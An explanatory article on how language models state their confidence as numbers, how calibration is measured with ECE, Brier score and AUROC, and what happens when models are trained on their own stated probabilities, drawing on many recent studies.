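# Training language models on their own stated probabilities to improve calibration

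## What does it mean for a model's stated probability to be calibrated?

When asked how likely its answer to a question is to be right, a language model can give a number, such as "80%". This number is its stated probability, which many papers call verbalized confidence. A model's stated probabilities are calibrated if, over many answers, they match how often the model is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it marks 80% are right.

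People who cannot check an answer themselves depend on the model's stated probability matching how often it is right. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who receives a wrong diagnosis from a model. The doctor may act on it if the model reports high confidence, but may choose a safer treatment if the reported confidence is low. Current models often report very high confidence even when they are wrong, which Li and colleagues attribute to a lack of explicit training in expressing calibrated uncertainty.

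Developers can try to improve a model's calibration by training it on its own stated probabilities. If the model only learns to repeat those probabilities, it gets no new information about which ones were wrong. Other methods provide that information by correcting each probability before the model trains on it, or by rewarding the model based on how well the probability matches the outcome.

### How a model produces text, and what training changes

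Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, one token gets picked, and the text grows by that token. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as

$$P(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A setting called temperature controls how the model picks each token. At temperature 1 the model draws tokens according to their probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one.

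Pretraining adjusts the model to give high probability to the tokens that come next in a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about Florida's governor, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

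Part of that further training is fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example responses collected by developers, token by token, as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete response, a grader gives it a score (the reward), and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. When answers can be checked, as in mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is correctness-only reinforcement learning, which most papers call RLVR.

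Next-token training penalises a model for putting 99% on a token that follows only 60% of the time, but a reward based only on correctness has no such penalty for overconfidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) points out that this kind of reward gives a lucky guess the same credit as a well-founded answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) makes the same criticism of the tests that developers use to compare models. If a right answer earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing always has the better expected score.

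Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and the fine-tuned version after preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. They checked how well the agreement among a model's sampled answers matched its accuracy. The preference-optimised version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

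### A stated probability is more text

When a model writes "Confidence: 80%", it produces the "80" in the same way as every other token. It computes a probability for "80", "90", "95" and so on, then outputs one of them. Li and colleagues read the whole distribution over the tokens 0 to 100. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does something similar with decimals, computing the expected confidence from the probabilities of the ten digits that can follow "0.". The confidence a model states is easy to confuse with the probability it assigns to the token stating it. For example, a model can assign 99% probability to the token "60", but the confidence it states by writing that token is 60%.

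So nothing in how a model produces the number guarantees that it is accurate. A base model has learned to write such numbers from human text. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) doubt that this could be enough, because most people are poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. The number may still carry information. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found signals inside a model, right after the end of its answer, that shape the confidence it later writes.

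### Four sources of confidence

A model's stated probability is one of several ways to estimate its confidence, and training methods often use one estimate to correct another.

A model computes token probabilities as it generates an answer, so they require no extra generation. Their product tends to be lower for longer answers, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses their geometric mean instead. This score is a sensible measure of confidence on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single letter. In free text, a claim's probability is split among its possible wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so each wording can score low even when the claim's total probability is high. The score also depends on the text before the answer. When Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the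 preceding text, the average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had elicited the answer.

P(True) avoids the paraphrase problem by asking the model to judge a given answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model the question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability of the option "True" as the confidence, so the model did not need to write anything. Spelling still affects this probability, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the common variants of each word, with and without capitals or a leading space.

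Answer consistency measures confidence by how often a model gives the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 responses to the same question at temperature 1, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. If 40 of the 50 amount to "Paris", the confidence is 80%. The method requires generating 50 responses instead of one and deciding which of them mean the same. It does not work at temperature 0, because every sample is identical and the share is always 100%. A model can also give the same wrong answer 50 times, so agreement does not guarantee correctness, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes.

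The stated number takes only a few extra tokens and works even where a company gives users only the text. How it is requested varies between studies. Kim and Kang ask for the best guess and its probability together. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) has the model rate its own finished response from 0 to 100. *Position* (2026), an argument for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a version in which the model gives the number before it answers.

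A stated probability means something different depending on whether the model gives it before or after answering. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, writes "Canberra" seven times in ten and "Sydney" three times. Before it answers, 70% is the correct probability that it will be right. Once it has written "Sydney", 70% is too high, and a model that made good use of that answer would state a lower probability. Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that, strictly, a finished answer's chance of being right is either 0 or 1, but that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain which it is. The "true chance" that a finished answer is right is therefore shorthand for how often answers like it are right, given the information the predictor can use.

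Researchers with access to a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a token, can also use a probe. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from those activations whether the model's answer is right. Its prediction comes from outside the model, unlike a stated probability, which the model outputs itself.

### Calibration and discrimination

Write $q$ for the stated probability of an answer and $y$ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if

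$$\Pr(y=1\mid q=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p\text{ that it states.}$$

Calibration is defined over a set of answers, so one wrong answer given at 90% doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated. A calibrated model should get about one in ten such answers wrong. Calibration also depends on the set of questions, so a model can be calibrated on trivia but badly miscalibrated on algebra.

Calibration is distinct from discrimination, which is the degree to which a model states higher probabilities for right answers than for wrong ones, whatever the exact values. Three common measures weigh calibration and discrimination differently.

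Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into groups with similar stated probabilities, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is a group and $N$ is the number of answers. Researchers usually use ten groups, and how they draw them affects the ECE. The Brier score is the mean of $(q-y)^2$ over all answers, and it depends on both calibration and discrimination. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for no separation. Lower values are better for ECE and the Brier score, while higher values are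 better for AUROC.

Take twenty answers. The model marks ten of them 90% and ten 60%, and in each group six are right.

- **ECE.** The 90% group has a gap of 0.3 and the 60% group has none. Each holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.15.
- **Brier score.** In the 90% group, six right answers cost $0.1^2$ each and four wrong ones $0.9^2$ each, 3.3 in all. In the 60% group the sum is $6\times0.4^2+4\times0.6^2=2.4$. Dividing 5.7 by 20 gives 0.285.
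- **AUROC.** Twelve right and eight wrong answers make 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher number in 24 pairs, the lower in 24, and ties in 48. That gives $(24+24)/96=0.5$.

If the model instead marks all twenty answers 60% and twelve are right, ECE falls to 0 and calibration is perfect. But because every answer gets the same probability, a user can't tell which ones to double-check. A model can also separate right from wrong answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives the twelve right answers 40% and the eight wrong ones 30%, its average stated probability is 36%, far below its 60% accuracy.

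| Stated probabilities for the same twenty answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 90%, ten at 60%, six right in each | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| All at 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| Right answers at 40%, wrong answers at 30% | 0.48 | 0.252 | 1 |

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness. They then asked the model for its confidence. It got 63.0% of the answers right, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores.

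### Why squared error favours the true number

Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states $q$. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(q-y)^2\bigr]=p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The term $p(1-p)$ does not depend on $q$, and $(q-p)^2$ is smallest, namely zero, at $q=p$ and nowhere else.

A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Squared error is proper, but the absolute difference between $q$ and $y$ is not. Its expected penalty is $p(1-q)+(1-p)q$, which is a straight line in $q$. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.48, while stating 100% gives only 0.40. Under squared error, the expected penalties are 0.24 and 0.40. Training on absolute difference would therefore teach a model to exaggerate, even if every answer were graded correctly.

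By the same formula, the ten answers in the table at 60% have an average Brier score of $0.6\times0.4=0.24$. The ten at 90% have the same 0.24 plus $0.3^2=0.09$ for the misstatement. Restating every answer at 60% removes the extra 0.09, but to get below 0.24 the model has to distinguish answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. If it could identify ten answers that were all right, mark them 100%, and give 20% to the other ten, of which two were right, the Brier score would drop to 0.08.

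### Three uses of a self-report in training

A self-report trace is the text in which a model reports its confidence. A short trace contains only the answer and the stated probability, while a full trace also includes the reasoning before them. If a trace ends in "Confidence: 90%" but answers of this kind are right only 60% of the time, the stated probability is miscalibrated.

One way to train a model on its stated probability is to add the trace containing it to the fine-tuning data unchanged. If the model wrote "90", the update makes it more likely to write "90" in similar places. This resembles distillation, the common practice of training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, except that here the model trains on its own outputs. The update doesn't depend on whether the answer was right.

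In relabelling, the developer replaces the model's stated "90" with a better estimate, such as "60", and fine-tunes the model on the edited text. The model still learns by imitation, so the result depends on how the developer chooses the new number. Li and colleagues list the sources used in earlier work: the model's accuracy over a group of similar questions, the agreement among repeated answers, or a model's judgement. They object to all three because questions in a group may differ in difficulty, repeated sampling takes more compute and is noisy, and a judging model adds its own bias.

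Scoring updates the model based on the error in its stated probability. If the model states 90% and a grader then checks its answer, the squared error is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. No one needs to know the correct probability in advance. Each outcome is only a 0 or a 1, but because squared error is a proper scoring rule, the model minimizes its average error over many answers by stating its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues train on this score with reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues apply a squared error directly to the model's probabilities for the tokens 0 to 100, so scoring does not require reinforcement learning.

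These uses differ in where they get information about whether answers are right. Copying uses no such information, while relabelling gets it from the corrected number, if the correction is based on graded answers, and scoring gets it from every outcome. *Position* points out that a model cannot compute for itself whether its answers are right, so calibration, unlike other kinds of self-consistency, needs an outside source of truth.

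### The origins in 2022

Earlier research on the calibration of language models mostly used token probabilities. In 2022, one paper asked models to judge their own answers, and another trained a model to write down its confidence. The first, by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, studied models of up to 52 billion parameters. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, was poorly calibrated when the model saw no worked examples, with typical values close to 50%, and improved when it saw twenty. The researchers also trained an additional output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly, using the share of right answers among 30 samples as the target. This output reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia, which it was trained on, but only 0.606 on a story-completion task. They had tried training the model to write its confidence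 as "0%", "10%", "20%" and so on, but dropped this when early experiments showed no major gains.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, had more success with it. They collected GPT-3's answers to about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, labelled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to state that number as its confidence. This is the crudest form of relabelling. As Lin and colleagues acknowledged, it can assign low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100" because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

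"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" tested the trained model on different kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below some limit, the model's stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.374 for GPT-3's token probabilities and 0.341 for a constant taken from the training set. On multiplication and division, the stated probabilities scored 0.155, the token probabilities 0.104 and the constant 0.153, so on this half of the test the stated probabilities were no better than the constant. The trained model also seemed to write a figure such as "96%" only if that exact figure had occurred in its training data, as one would expect if it produces probabilities as text.

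Lin and colleagues considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule the more principled method. They used fine-tuning because OpenAI's interface made it easier.

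## What information does a stated probability carry before any training on it?

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 before relying on the probabilities it stated. A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that chat models could state useful probabilities when asked, without being trained to do so. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat on trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. On trivia, ChatGPT's stated probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for the probabilities with which it produced its answers. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.024 and 0.078.

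Tian and colleagues compared stated probabilities with answer consistency. Many of the companies did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of the most common one. Later papers often cite the result as evidence that stated probabilities beat token probabilities, which is not quite what the study measured. The advantage of stated probabilities also varied. On the science questions, Claude 1's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.265, worse than the 0.216 from sampling. On TruthfulQA, all five models had an ECE of at least 0.34 when they stated a single guess and its probability. Asking ChatGPT for four guesses, each with a probability, cut its ECE there from 0.389 to 0.203.

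### Reasoning models change the comparison

In models that answer immediately, token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four such models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, on multiple-choice questions. The probability of the chosen option had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, depending on the model and the questions, while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68.

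This advantage mostly disappears in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before the answer. In Kumaran's tests of these models, stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of seven comparisons. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference in Qwen3-14B. On trivia, the model's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.636 for the token probabilities of its answers.

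*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* offers the explanation that a reasoning model's decision tokens only repeat the conclusion its reasoning has already reached, so their probabilities carry no information about confidence. If the reasoning ends with "so it must be Sydney", the model will write "Sydney" with a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was weak.

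The ranking of the two measures also depends on how researchers take them, as Kim and Kang found when they varied the protocol.

### How accurate are the numbers from recent models?

Stated probabilities can be very good on easy questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash 100 trivia questions and kept 99 after checking the answer key. Claude Sonnet 5 got 92% right, and its stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.048 and an AUROC of 0.937. DeepSeek Flash got 91% right, with an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.956. The ECEs and AUROCs are rough estimates because the models made only eight and nine mistakes, respectively.

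Checking the answer key showed that automatic scoring had marked several right answers as wrong, such as "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". When a model gives a right answer at 95% confidence and it is marked wrong, the model looks overconfident, so such errors in a benchmark make models seem worse calibrated than they are.

Calibration is much worse on hard questions. Scale AI ranks models on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and computes a root-mean-square calibration error from the confidence that each model states. This is like ECE, but it takes the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count for more. The error is always at least as large as the difference between a model's average stated probability and its accuracy, so the average stated probability can't be higher than the accuracy plus the error.

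| Model (figures of 18 February 2026) | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ceiling on average stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 89% |

Gemini has the highest accuracy in the table but not the lowest calibration error. Part of the error may come from wrong reference answers. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the reference answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Even the same error rate across the whole set would not explain calibration errors of 46 points and more.

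### High numbers for almost everything

Models use only a small part of the probability scale. In tests by Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B stated a probability near 90% for almost every answer on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.085, because a nearly constant probability is nearly calibrated on any dataset where the model's accuracy is close to it.

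The same habit produces large errors on harder questions. Qwen3-14B answered 73% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 7% of those in SimpleQA Verified, a harder set of factual questions. If all of its calibration error is overconfidence, its average stated probability would have fallen from roughly 91% to 73%. The stated probability therefore responded to difficulty, but it fell by about 18 points while accuracy fell by 66.

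A model's stated probabilities are also often inconsistent with each other. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes a model that gives answer A with 100% confidence and then, when asked again, answer B with 95%. If only one of two answers can be right, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. For a third of the trivia questions, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence in mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 200%. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* reports that models assign lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Common methods for reducing calibration error left such contradictions unchanged. A model can be calibrated on average and still contradict itself, because calibration measures only how well its probabilities match outcomes.

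### Where the overconfidence comes from

One source of overconfidence is training on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its scores become the reward in reinforcement learning. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, suspected that reward models give higher scores to responses that state high confidence. They took responses from a benchmark that pairs better answers with worse ones, added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end, and compared the scores of copies that differed only in this number. The reward models consistently gave the higher score to the copy with the higher number, even when the response was the worse one in its pair.

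Leng and colleagues compared two publicly available models with earlier versions from before preference training. As expected, the earlier versions gave confidence scores across the whole scale from 0 to 10, while the later ones mostly gave scores at the top.

A reward model's bias toward high stated confidence can only affect training if the language model states its confidence during training. Experiments with Llama 3 8B are consistent with this. When no training prompt asked for confidence, preference training had mixed effects on calibration, and ECE fell on four of six test sets. (These figures are for answers given without reasoning.) When a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for confidence, ECE rose on five of the six. The researchers then kept those prompts but fine-tuned the reward model to reward high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. ECE was lower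 on all six sets than with the original reward model. Since only the reward model differed between these two runs, its bias must have caused at least part of the overconfidence.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness has no such bias, because the reward doesn't depend on the stated probability. But it also doesn't correct overconfidence, and it could raise confidence indirectly. If confident-sounding responses are more often right, rewarding right answers also makes confident-sounding text more likely.

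In an extreme case, Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model scored no better than one that always states 100%. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* also found that training only for correctness produces "extremely overconfident models", while fine-tuning on examples gives much better calibration but smaller gains in performance. But that study concerns the probabilities of the tokens that state a decision, so it is only indirect evidence about stated confidence.

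### What a probe finds in the same model

If a model stated a poor probability because it had no better information, better training labels could do little for it. Xi and colleagues tested this by comparing the stated probability with a probe's prediction. They fitted a logistic regression to predict whether Qwen3-14B's answer would be right from its activations at the last token before the answer, after it had finished reasoning. They trained the probe on 10,000 graded TriviaQA questions and tested it on four sets of 1,000 factual questions, with ten responses to each question.

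| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE of stated probability | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe also did better than the stated probability on Brier score and AUROC. On EntityQuestions, for instance, the probe had an AUROC of 0.913, while Qwen's stated probability had one of 0.812. All of these findings also held for a second model, Ministral 3 8B.

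This comparison favors the probe, which was trained on graded answers while the stated number was not. A fairer comparison first corrects the stated number using the same kind of data. Xi and colleagues did this with isotonic regression, which maps each stated number to the accuracy seen at that level while keeping the numbers in order. For example, it might turn every "90" into "70". On TriviaQA, the correction removed the whole gap, with an ECE of 0.013. When they applied the same correction to the other three datasets, the average ECE was 0.274, compared with about 0.06 for the probe. So a wrong scale explains nearly all of the stated number's error on familiar questions. On unfamiliar questions, the probe still adjusts to their difficulty, while the corrected number mostly doesn't.

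This suggests that the model encodes more about its chance of being right than its stated probability shows. It mainly encodes which questions it can answer. For questions that Qwen answered correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others, Xi and colleagues found that the probe distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.650. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as choosing the most common answer.

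Gemma 4 31B is a counterexample. Kumaran trained a probe on its activations to predict whether its answers to multiple-choice questions were correct, and the probe's AUROC levelled off at about 0.66. Combining the model's stated confidence with its token probabilities did about as well, so in this case the activations held little information about correctness that these simpler measures had missed.

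### Does the number measure willingness to commit?

Kumaran argues that stated confidence reflects whether a model will stand by its answer more than whether the answer is right. In these experiments, a model first answers a question and rates its confidence. Later it sees its answer again and chooses between submitting it to a user and replying "I don't know". The first step does not mention this choice.

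Kumaran computed one AUROC for how well a model's confidence rating predicts whether its answer is right, and another for how well it predicts whether the model will submit that answer. Over 46 combinations of model, questions, prompt and rating format, the AUROC for submission was on average 0.16 higher than the AUROC for correctness. For token probabilities, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero. The pattern also appeared in 15 of 16 combinations with reasoning models.

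This difference proves little by itself. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model submits every answer it rates above 50%. Its rating predicts with certainty whether it will submit an answer, but three in ten of the answers it rates at 70% are still wrong. The rating would therefore predict submission much better than correctness, even though it measures only the chance of being right.

Kumaran therefore ran a second test on the four models that answer without reasoning, removing from the stated confidence whatever the token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would submit its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was right (median 0.49). When Kumaran instead removed from the token probabilities whatever the stated confidence could predict, the remainder still predicted correctness (0.69).

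Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component tied to commitment. The same result could arise if the model forms a single, imperfect estimate of its chance of being right, and both the stated number and the later decision depend on it. The estimate's errors would then show up in both, so the remainder would predict the decision but not the truth, as Kumaran found. Kumaran allows for something like this, accepting that the number may still be a subjective estimate of being correct. Under either explanation, a high number is better evidence that the model will stick to its answer than that the answer is right.

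A probe on Gemma 4 31B's activations could predict whether the model would later withhold its answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. The probe read the activations right after the model had answered, before any prompt had mentioned withholding. Kumaran and colleagues had found the signals that shape stated confidence at this same position. Adding a pattern specific to low stated confidence to the model's activations caused it to withhold more answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had already found that stated confidence helps predict abstention beyond what token probabilities predict, although it is worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

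Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied the geometry of these signals in three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used linear probes, which estimate a quantity from how far the activations extend in some direction. They fitted one probe to how often the model answers a question correctly and another to the confidence it states, then measured the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

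A cosine near zero is limited evidence that two probes' readings are unrelated. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. Probes with perpendicular directions can also give correlated readings, because activations tend to vary along several directions together. The result does show that the model has no single "confidence" direction that serves both purposes.

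Miao and Ungar also found that the relationship depends on the task. They recomputed the two directions as the difference between the average activations for high and low values. The cosine between them rose as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, without solving the problem, but fell as low as −0.63 when it did both in the same response. Most methods in use ask for the answer and the number together, as in the condition where the two signals conflicted.

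### When the stated number is the best signal available

A model's stated confidence can be flawed and still be better calibrated than other measures of its confidence. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on deciding whether students' science answers met the marking criteria. It compared three measures of confidence in each decision: a self-report from 1 to 10, the agreement among five samples, and the probability of the "yes" or "no" token. Self-reports had an average ECE of 0.166, against 0.229 for agreement and 0.235 for token probability. They were best on all three datasets, for both small and large models.

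Agreement between samples did badly because the samples rarely disagreed. In 89.5% of cases all five gave the same verdict, which counts as 100% confidence, although the models graded only about three quarters of the answers correctly. Meyer and colleagues saw the same weakness in their trivia test. For Claude Sonnet 5, agreement with three extra samples had an AUROC of 0.790, well below the 0.937 for its stated probability, and all three samples repeated the same wrong answer for two of its eight mistakes.

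The graders' self-reports had the lowest ECE of the three but were not good on other measures. Their AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.64, and for the larger models, token probability had a higher AUROC on two of the three datasets. On every dataset and for both sizes of model, the self-reports also had a worse Brier score than the graders would have got by always stating their overall accuracy on that dataset. For example, the larger models were right 78.3% of the time on SciEntsBank, a set of short science answers. Stating 78.3% for every decision would give a Brier score of $0.783\times0.217=0.170$, while the self-reports scored 0.183.

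Unlike a constant, though, the self-reports can help a teacher choose which decisions to check. On SciEntsBank, a teacher could accept the most confident 31% of the larger models' decisions without review while keeping errors to 10%. The share was 20% with token probability and 0.4% with agreement. On longer chemistry answers, it was only 3.8% with self-reports.

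## What happens when a model is trained on its own confidence without correction?

A model trained on its own stated probabilities without correction stays about as overconfident as before. Training can smooth out random variation in the probabilities, but it can't remove an error that most of them share, because nothing in the training data shows that they are too high.

### Why the shared error survives

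Call the model that wrote the reports the source, and the model that trains on them the student. Take all questions of one kind $x$, meaning questions that the student can't tell apart when it chooses a number. The source's reports $r$ on these questions have an average $m(x)$ and some scatter around it. If the student states $f(x)$ and trains on squared error against the reports, its expected loss is

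$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x)-r)^2\mid x\bigr]=\bigl(f(x)-m(x)\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}(r\mid x).$$

The variance doesn't depend on the student, so the loss is smallest at $f(x)=m(x)$. The Brier score is lowest on average at the true probability for the same reason, but its targets are outcomes, whose average is the accuracy. Here the targets are the source's reports, so the loss doesn't depend on accuracy.

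Suppose the source reports 85%, 90%, 90% and 95% confidence on questions that it answers correctly 60% of the time. The student learns to output the average, 90%. The reports' mean squared distance from the correct value of 60 is 912.5, of which 900 comes from their average error of 30 points and 12.5 from their scatter. Training removes only the scatter. If the scatter is unrelated to which answers are right, the expected Brier score falls from 0.331 to 0.330, whereas an output of 60% would lower it to 0.240.

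Fine-tuning on text does not use squared error. It penalises the student for giving low probability to the tokens in the trace. If $s(r\mid x)$ is the share of reports that say $r$, and $\pi(r\mid x)$ is the student's probability of writing $r$, the expected loss on the number is

$$-\sum_r s(r\mid x)\,\log \pi(r\mid x),$$

which is smallest when $\pi$ equals $s$. The student in the example would then write "85" a quarter of the time, "90" half of the time and "95" a quarter of the time. Its average is still 90, and now even the scatter survives, unless the user averages several reports or sets the temperature to 0. Temperature 0 can add overconfidence. If the source reports 50, 90, 90 and 90, the average is 80, but the student writes 90 every time.

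Scatter in the source's numbers can also be informative, because the source may give lower numbers mostly to its wrong answers. If the student can recognise those answers from the reasoning, it can learn to give them lower numbers too. Otherwise, it learns an average across those answers and the rest, and discrimination gets worse.

### Fine-tuning on unchanged traces

Xi and colleagues ran this experiment with Qwen3-14B as the source. Their prompt asked the model to think step by step about its confidence, then give an answer and a score from 1 to 100. They sampled 20 responses to each of 15,000 TriviaQA training questions, using a temperature of 1.5 for variety, and kept at most one per question. They rejected responses whose reasoning contained several confidence numbers, or one that contradicted the final score. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, then rated how well the wording of each remaining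 response matched its score, and only responses with the top rating were kept. This left 14,951 responses, and the researchers used 10,000 of them.

The student was Qwen3-14B-Base, the base model from the same family, so it had to learn the source's behavior from the traces. In their main method, Xi and colleagues replaced each stated number with a probe's prediction before fine-tuning. As a control, they fine-tuned a student on the original numbers. They tested both students on the same four question sets they had used to test the probe, of which only TriviaQA had been used in training.

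| Test questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Source | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.907 | 0.825 | 0.184 |
| TriviaQA | Student, numbers unchanged | 0.747 | 0.159 | 0.906 | 0.814 | 0.173 |
| Average of the other three | Source | 0.258 | 0.542 | 0.800 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Average of the other three | Student, numbers unchanged | 0.281 | 0.522 | 0.803 | 0.723 | 0.446 |

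On the three other sets, ECE fell slightly, from 0.542 to 0.522, but not because the student stated lower probabilities. If all of the calibration error is overconfidence, the average stated probability equals accuracy plus ECE. That gives about 91% on TriviaQA and 80% on the other sets for both the source and the student, a rough estimate because some responses contained no readable number. ECE fell by about two points because the student's accuracy was about two points higher, which Xi and colleagues attribute to starting from the base model. With the probe's predictions in place of the stated numbers, ECE on the three sets fell to 0.113.

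### How closely the student follows the source

An unchanged average could hide changes on individual questions. So Xi and colleagues sorted 1,000 TriviaQA questions by the source model's stated confidence, divided them into ten equal groups, and compared the source model with a student model trained on the source's scores.

| Group of questions | Source states | Source is right | Student states |
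|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 67.5% | 14.1% | 75.6% |
| Second | 80.3% | 33.1% | 81.7% |
| Third | 86.6% | 42.3% | 86.7% |
| Fourth | 90.7% | 54.6% | 90.6% |
| Fifth | 93.8% | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| Highest tenth | 98.9% | 98.9% | 97.2% |

The source's average confidence was within five points of its accuracy in every group from the fifth upwards, so copying it did little harm there. The source was overconfident in the four lowest groups, and the student copied that overconfidence almost exactly, though in the lowest group it was even more confident than the source.

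The student's stated probabilities are also less extreme at both ends of the range. Averaging over questions that the student can't tell apart would have this effect. But some of the change would appear without any training, because questions land in the lowest group partly by chance, and a new set of stated probabilities for them would tend to be higher.

Xi and colleagues also compared both models with the probe, whose predictions on TriviaQA were close to the true accuracy. On the quarter of questions where the source's confidence most exceeded the probe's prediction, the source differed from the probe by 0.575 on average. The student differed slightly more, by 0.588.

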